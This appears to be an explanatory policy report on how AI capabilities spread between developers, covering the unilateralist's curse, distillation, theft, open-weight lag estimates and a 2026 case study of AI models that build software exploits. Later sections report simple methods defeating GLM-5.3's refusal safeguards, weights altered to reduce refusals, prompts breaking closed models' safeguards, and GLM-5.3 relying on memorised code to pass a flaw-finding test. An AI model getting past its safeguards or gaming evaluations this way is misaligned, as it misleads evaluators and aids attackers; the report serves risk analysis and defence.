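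How much this helps depends on the defenders' speed. Let D be the average time they need to put protection in place, and A the average time attackers need to get a substitute. Commey shows that with constant rates, and no open release in the meantime, the chance that the defenders finish first is

A / (A + D)

If the defenders need about 5 months and the attackers about 13, the defenders have a 72% chance of finishing first. If the defenders need 24 months and the attackers 3, the chance is about 11%, however long the developer waits before a public release.

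### The unilateralist's curse

An open release may come early even if every developer is careful and wants what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of N agents, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the action's value to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the true value is negative, so nobody should act. If each agent would mistakenly act with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is

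1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.1 and N = 5, this is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues call the problem the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, even if the average opinion is sensible.

The curse is strongest for actions that are only moderately harmful. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1, the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. If the true value is −3, the chance is less than 1% with five agents, because errors that large are rare. If all the developers rely on the same safety tests, their errors will be partly shared, and the chance of a mistaken release will be lower than the formula implies.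 When p is 0.1 and all five developers share exactly the same error, that chance is 10%.

One of the paper's historical examples is probably also a case of near-simultaneous discovery. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he told nobody, and others may have kept quiet for the same reason. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to tell them. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, was wrong to release a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and the rabbits' descendants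 destroyed large areas of farmland.

The problem is worse when nobody can undo the action. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that open-weight releases are irreversible because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. These people could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. But some evidence is dangerous to share, and people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree.

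Each agent could also correct for the curse privately, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's typical error is 1, and the action is as likely to be good as bad. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

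If the agents still disagree, they can accept a common decision while keeping their own opinions. They might follow an existing law, put one person in charge or hold a vote. If five agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release, a single appointed decision-maker gets it wrong 10% of the time, but a majority does so only 0.9% of the time. The vote loses this advantage if all five make the same error. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

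A vote is useless if one participant intends to release regardless of the result. National laws may only shift the problem from developers to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for the rest. AI developers may also have no established procedure to defer to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised limits on open-weight releases as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for implementing them.

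Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new molecule does little harm, because later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

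The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* questions the assumption that agents act on their own impressions alone. An agent's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and an agent who realises this will be more cautious. In one example, 15 people each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's impression is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a bad paper has a 99% chance of being published. If they reason strategically, someone with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time, which lowers that chance to 43%. A majority vote would still do far better, approving a bad paper less than 2% of the time.

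Both calculations assume that everyone wants the same thing, but AI companies also want revenue. A company that gains users from an open release is more likely to judge the release safe, and a company that sells exclusive access is more likely to judge it dangerous. Their errors would then be biased as well as random, and correcting for the curse would not remove the bias.

A more basic objection is that people who act alone often do good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that fear of punishment and loyalty to one's group already discourage people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same difficulty with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful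 dissent may be easier to remember than failures, and that the imagined vote could include the people affected by the secret as well as those who hold it. The second reply would support an employee who wants to reveal that a company is hiding a danger. But it makes the rule harder to apply, since the employee has to guess how people would vote on information they have never seen.

The arithmetic is the same when any one member of a group can block a good action. Suppose five developers discover a flaw that all their models share, and they will warn the public only if all five agree. If the warning would do good but each developer has a 10% chance of mistakenly objecting, there is a 41% chance that no warning goes out. Letting any developer issue the warning would almost remove that risk, but one developer's misjudged warning could then help attackers find the flaw. A veto is easier to justify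 for releasing model weights than for warnings, because a developer can still publish the weights later, while a late warning may be useless.

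## How does a capability spread, and how fast?

Once one developer has a capability, others can work out the method themselves, read about it, hire people who know it, train on the first model's answers, steal the model, or download a similar one that somebody has released. Some routes leave the newcomer more work than others. A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge that the new employer still has to turn into a model, while a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. As costs fall, more organisations can try to acquire the capability.

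### Learning how to build a model

Secrecy can't stop a rival from developing the same capability independently, because the rival learns at most that the first developer succeeded. Independent development can be quick for a company that already has a strong model. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3, which has stronger hacking capabilities, in August. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai used the same base model for both and attributed the gains to further training in longer and more varied task environments. This is the company's own account, and it leaves open whether any of the training data came from other developers' models.

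A shortage of chips can slow independent work. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting these chips from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on such rentals.

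Once a method is published, rivals don't have to discover it themselves, but they still have to train a model. The case of o1 suggests that even an outline of a method may be enough for rivals to follow within a few months. Companies can slow this kind of spread by publishing less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023) point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that by 2023, methods for training models more cheaply were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

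A recruit can also tell the new employer which approaches failed, information that companies seldom publish. The employer still has to train a model, so the capability may take many months to appear. Contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor could slow the spread by this route, but courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, rarely enforce them.

### Distillation

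To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer never obtains the stronger model's weights, and it learns how that model responds only on the kinds of task it asks about.

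Distillation can't start until the copier has access to the stronger model's answers, so restricting access delays it. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. But Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5 was on sale to the public. A copier could therefore have learned general programming from Fable 5, even if the safeguards blocked questions about hacking. Nobody has shown that Z.ai did this. Outsiders also can't tell when distillation began, since a company that copies a rival has no reason to publish the date.

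US developers have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models. OpenAI, for example, accused DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware says distillation is widely believed to explain the fast progress of Chinese developers, though several of the leading ones deny it. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. US companies also hide more of their models' reasoning, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was having to deal with this. If the report is right, DeepSeek had probably been using reasoning from US models, but a second-hand report about one company is weak evidence.

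Neither the accusations nor the denials establish what happened. An investigator would need usage records linking the queries to the accused company, and then either its training data or distinctive errors in its model to show that it had trained on the answers. Even if it did train on them, the company might have reached the same level a little later without them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a different explanation, mainly how soon Chinese developers release a model after training it.

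If distillation explains much of the followers' speed, better defences against it should lengthen their lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag of Chinese models could grow from 3–6 months to about 9, but it attributes this to both chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag would not show which of the two had caused it.

### Theft and open release

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability at once. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At one gigabit per second, a file of that size takes three and a half hours to copy. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying it would take two weeks,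 which would give security staff more time to notice the theft.

Open release gives everyone the model's weights, which a thief would otherwise have to steal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can then no longer monitor how people use the model or ban a user, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A developer can slow the spread of a capability by this route only before the release.

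Many people who can download the best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, can't run them. In Mozilla's report on open models, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. But models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

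People without the chips can also pay a hosting company to run a model for them. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Customers of hosting companies have less freedom than people with their own hardware, because the company can monitor them and close their accounts.

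### Falling cost: the access and performance effects

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper because chips do more calculation per dollar and better algorithms need less calculation. Pilz and colleagues call the combination *compute efficiency*. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training compute, and this function improves from one year t to the next:

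p = fₜ(i), with fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i)

The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more organisations can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same amount of money buys higher performance over time, so the richest developers can build more capable systems than before.

GPT-3 is an early example of the access effect in language models. OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train it in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of any given level of capability will fall a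 thousandfold in five years, or by a factor of about four a year.

Suppose compute efficiency rises fourfold every year, capability X costs $100 million to reach today, and the leading developer spends $100 million a year on training.

| Years from now | Cost of reaching X | What the leader's $100 million buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $400 million |
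| 2 | $6.3 million | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $6.4 billion |
| 5 | $0.1 million | $102 billion |

A company with $25 million reaches X after one year, and a university group with $100,000 after five. But when the company reaches X, the leader can train a model that would cost $400 million today, so the company is still a year behind. If the leader doubles its spending each year and the company does not, the leader will be spending eight times as much as the company after one year, and the company will then be 18 months behind. Leaders have raised their spending, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train.

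The leader keeps its advantage as long as extra spending still improves performance and the improvement is still useful. Private algorithms and custom chips can widen the advantage by improving the leader's efficiency faster than everyone else's. The advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would be of little use. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows both situations. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

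A leading developer can keep its customers even after losing its technical advantage, for instance if those customers have built its model into their other software. In a contest such as financial trading, a very small advantage may be enough to win.

The leader's advantage does not cancel the access effect for a dangerous capability, because a malicious user doesn't need the best model if a weaker one is enough to cause serious harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leader's stronger model for protection, for example to find software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little compute from the start. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about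 a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The spread to open-weight models is the easiest to measure, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for computer security. AISI and CAISI run their own tests, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3. Mozilla estimated the lag using data from METR, a research non-profit that scores models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models complete with a 50% success rate.

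| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
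| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a long attack |
| CAISI, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Fitted trend | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, taking programs apart and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

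The long attack was on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so a model's progress on them overstates what it could do against a well-protected company.

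In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. Its summary for 2026 gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, but DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

DeepSeek's model was much cheaper to run, however. An attack run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help only with steps that the weaker model sometimes gets right.

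### Why the measurements differ

CAISI's figures for the lag are eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in general capability and four months for GLM-5.3 in hacking. Because they measure different capabilities, they do not show that the lag halved in 2026. The choice of tests matters even for a single model. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on the full set of tests but matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the cyber tests.

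Even on one test, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network as the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while those models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3 had caught up by July 2026 if one success is enough, but not if the standard is success in half of all attempts. On average, it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models.

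The choice of comparison model can change the estimated lag by several months. Four months before GLM-5.3's August launch, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six or seven months before the launch, in January or February, the best models were at about the level of Opus 4.6. AISI describes the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as one of the largest it has seen, so the difference between CAISI's estimate and Barry's matters a great deal in judging whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that comparable models "have now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. An index that leaves out models with restricted access can't settle whether GLM-5.3 had caught up.

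Developers also differ in how long they keep a finished model before releasing it. The true lag between two models is

lag between releases + time the leader held its model − time the follower held its own

Interconnects estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai sometimes takes longer, and held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks for safety checks. If a US company holds its model for three months and a follower holds its own for a week, a four-month lag between releases means that the follower reached the capability almost seven months after the US company did. The release lag is still the right measure of when the public gets access.

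Developers may also have trained on the material in a public test, which makes their models look more capable than they are. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with US models released about two months earlier. CAISI's evaluation, which included non-public tests, put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public programming test, close to GPT-5.5's 81%, but on a private test it scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The gap may be smaller on the public test because GLM-5.2 was familiar with it, or because that test is easier and scores bunch together near the top.

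Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) gives more direct evidence of familiarity. The security company Irregular had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the remembered code only supported what the model had already found, so not all of them were false successes. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. Familiarity shortens the measured lag only if it helps open-weight models more than closed ones.

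The statistical uncertainty is also large. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index. The first closed model to score higher appears to have been Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. With a score at the bottom of that range, it would lag closed models by at least eight months, and with one at the top, it would have been ahead of every closed model then on the index.

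Lags are also hard to compare across years. Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. When every model scores close to 100%, the lag seems to vanish. The blog post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* instead measures how long open-weight models took to reach each level of accuracy that a closed model had reached first. This gives a separate lag for each level, but there was very little data to extrapolate from.

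### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

If open-weight models stay four months behind while progress speeds up, the difference in ability grows. For a score that rises steadily,

gap in points ≈ points gained per year × lag in years

With a lag of four months, the gap is 2.3 points when the frontier rises by 7 points a year and 4.7 points when it rises by 14. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, and here too the same lag leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. A model that is L months behind can handle tasks 2^(−L/d) times as long as the leader's, where d is the doubling time in months. With a four-month lag, the follower manages tasks 71% as long as the leader's if the doubling time is eight months, but only half as long if it is four.

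In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI gives an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to rise 8 points. The two averages are compatible because the frontier rises in jumps. A new closed model can pass an open-weight model's level by a wide margin on a single day, and the lag counts only the time since that day. Epoch's October 2025 figure was 7 points, but this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has grown, because the scale has changed. Epoch then compared 7 points to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart in the 2026 data.

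Mozilla, by contrast, estimated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones about 15 months after closed models reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The prediction also looks doubtful if open-weight developers depend on closed-model developers for methods or training data, since they would lose that help as they caught up.

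The lag in months matters most to defenders who need time to fix their systems. Whether they can keep an advantage after that, by using a stronger model than the attackers have, depends on the gap in ability.

### Do more frontier developers shorten the lag?

There are good reasons to expect a capability to spread faster when several developers reach it at about the same time. With four companies at the frontier instead of one, a follower has more models to distil, more employees to recruit and more announcements to learn from. Having more followers should also speed up the spread. In the common-trend model of arrivals, with a spread of three months, raising the number of followers from two to five brings forward the arrival of the first follower by 1.8 months on average.

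The history since 2023 fits this expectation only loosely. GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year, so open-weight models took at least that long to overtake it. In early 2026, when four companies were too close to rank, the average lag was four months. But the number of strong followers had also grown. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI noted that more and more Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier. AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking tasks then fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

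But over much the same period, Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capability rose from three months to four. Any effect of having more developers was either too small to show in that measure or outweighed by something else. Followers also had more chips and better published methods in 2026 than in 2023, and either could have shortened the lag on hacking tasks even if the number of developers had not changed. The larger number of developers could even be a result of the short lag rather than its cause, since more companies will reach the frontier if something else makes catching up easier.

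Late 2026 may be a counterexample. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta had models in between, so the US frontier was still crowded, but Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, seemed to be falling further behind. Part of the difference came from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

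A better test would compare capabilities that needed similar compute and appeared at about the same time, some reached by a single closed developer and others by several developers. Too few such capabilities have appeared since 2023 to separate the effect of the number of developers from the effects of everything else that changed.

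## What happened when AI hacking ability spread in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software (*vulnerabilities*) and write working code to attack them (*exploits*). Earlier models could do parts of this work, but Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability, so it did not put the model on sale. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

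### Two developers in 16 days

AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No model had finished the attack before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. On AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It could not complete the attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary computer systems, so the test did not show whether it could attack the industrial ones.

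These test networks have no defenders, and setting off alarms doesn't count against a model, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. It became the second model to complete the 32-step attack, and AISI judged its hacking ability to be similar to that of Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI is unlikely to have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, especially since it could not buy access to the model. AISI's explanation was that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. If so, models with similar general ability will tend to have similar hacking ability, whether or not their developers want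 them to have it.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's February trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had estimated then that the length of hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7months, already faster than the eight months it had estimated the previous November. AISI could not tell whether the new results were a single jump or the start of an even faster trend. Two companies made the jump in the same month, which suggests a common cause, such as similar training methods or amounts of compute, more than a secret that only Anthropic had.

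### From restricted access to open weights

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI. The model was weaker than Mythos Preview, but its weights were open, so anyone could download it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it cost roughly half as much to run as the US models it rivalled on long tasks. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that its low cost and open availability made it the more urgent problem. In his view, criminal groups seldom depend on one difficult task, so a model that helps a little with all their tasks could make more difference than one that excels at finding security flaws.

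In the same month, the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model on public sale. Anthropic then suspended it worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Fable 5 was back on sale by the time Z.ai launched its next model, but customers had learned that they could suddenly lose a US model through no fault of their own. Nobody could take GLM-5.2 away from them. A restriction meant to slow the spread of a capability can therefore increase demand for versions that nobody controls.

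OpenAI meanwhile relaxed the limits on GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the new version did better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. It also noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. For example, the security company Aisle claimed that the AI tools it sells outperformed Mythos in several tests.

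On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities by giving it practice tasks. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations have to register to use the models most capable of building exploits.

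Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to the way Anthropic had handled Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company argued developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, so the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to make the model refuse less, and it could still do most of its normal work. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that defeated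 the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But xAI and Google can fix their models for all users at once.

### Had GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic compared the two models on ExploitBench, using flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If every attempt were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.3, so the result is compatible with no difference at all. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are unlikely to be independent, which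 makes the comparison less precise still. (CAISI's score of 57% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark is much higher, apparently because it gives credit for partial progress.)

On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four of 100 tasks, where neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 had succeeded. Researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers found others in wireless and graphics drivers. These sessions are better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model than of what it can do alone.

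Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its own models, so it gains if governments and customers see open-weight models as dangerous. But it also has a reason to deny that a rival has caught up with its best-known model, and its tests suggest that Z.ai had nearly done so. Its commercial interest favors only the finding that Z.ai's safeguards are weak, so confirmation by others matters more for its claims about safeguards.

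In September, CAISI, which doesn't sell models, judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI's estimate of the lag would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with Mythos Preview, while Barry's longer estimate would put it below. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 often relied on remembered code, which is a reason to be careful with any test that uses published flaws. Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 months after Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included more written accounts of the Chrome flaws.

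When the consulting firm Booz Allen planted a familiar flaw in some code, nearly every model it tested found it, whether American or Chinese, open or closed. But all nine frontier models missed a genuine flaw they had not seen before in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. One flaw is a very small sample, and Anthropic's researchers did find new ones with GLM-5.3. Still, a high score on known flaws is poor evidence of how many new ones a model would find.

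### How long was the adaptation window?

The *adaptation window* is the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. AISI calls much the same thing "preparation time", by which it means the period when defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. For Mythos Preview, the length of the window depends on what counts as wide availability:

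| Event that might end the window | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards | 23 April | 16 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, which completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts | 27 July | 111 |
| Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 |

The first figure is too short if OpenAI's safeguards stopped most attackers, and the last is too long if Kimi K3 was already good enough for them. Attackers who needed only the abilities of GLM-5.2 had an even shorter wait. For Anthropic, the window began before April because it had the model before announcing it.

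Anthropic created this window by restricting its model, but other developers' releases determined when it ended.

### What did defenders do with the time?

Through Project Glasswing, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. These discoveries protect users only after the software's maintainers have written fixes and users have installed them. Somebody also has to check that each reported flaw is real and matters. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* reports that the researchers behind the CyberGym benchmark had to sort through 759 program crashes to confirm nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. If AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can check and repair them, the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows, and anyone who stole that list could use it to choose targets.

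Firefox is one of the best-described cases. The browser's developers used Mythos Preview to search its code and found flaws that years of automated testing had missed, including one in how it lays out tables. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that a number of the flaws would do no harm on their own. A browser runs each web page inside a *sandbox*, a restricted process that keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer. Many of the flaws would have let an attacker escape the sandbox, but only after taking over the sandboxed process through another flaw. Repairing either flaw stops the attack, so defenders don't have to find every flaw an attacker could use.

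The British government tried the new models on its own systems. Tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how the models perform in practice, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that two pilot schemes helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government. That figure is smaller than Glasswing's, but it counts vulnerabilities that were fixed as well as found. In the same article, a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the government's wider plans contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

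A published fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Security specialists call the delay between a fix and its installation the *patch gap*. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and the model built eight working exploits without help. It did the same for eight of 21 fixes to the core of Microsoft Windows, without access to the source code. When Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models, they could also build exploits, but fewer of them.

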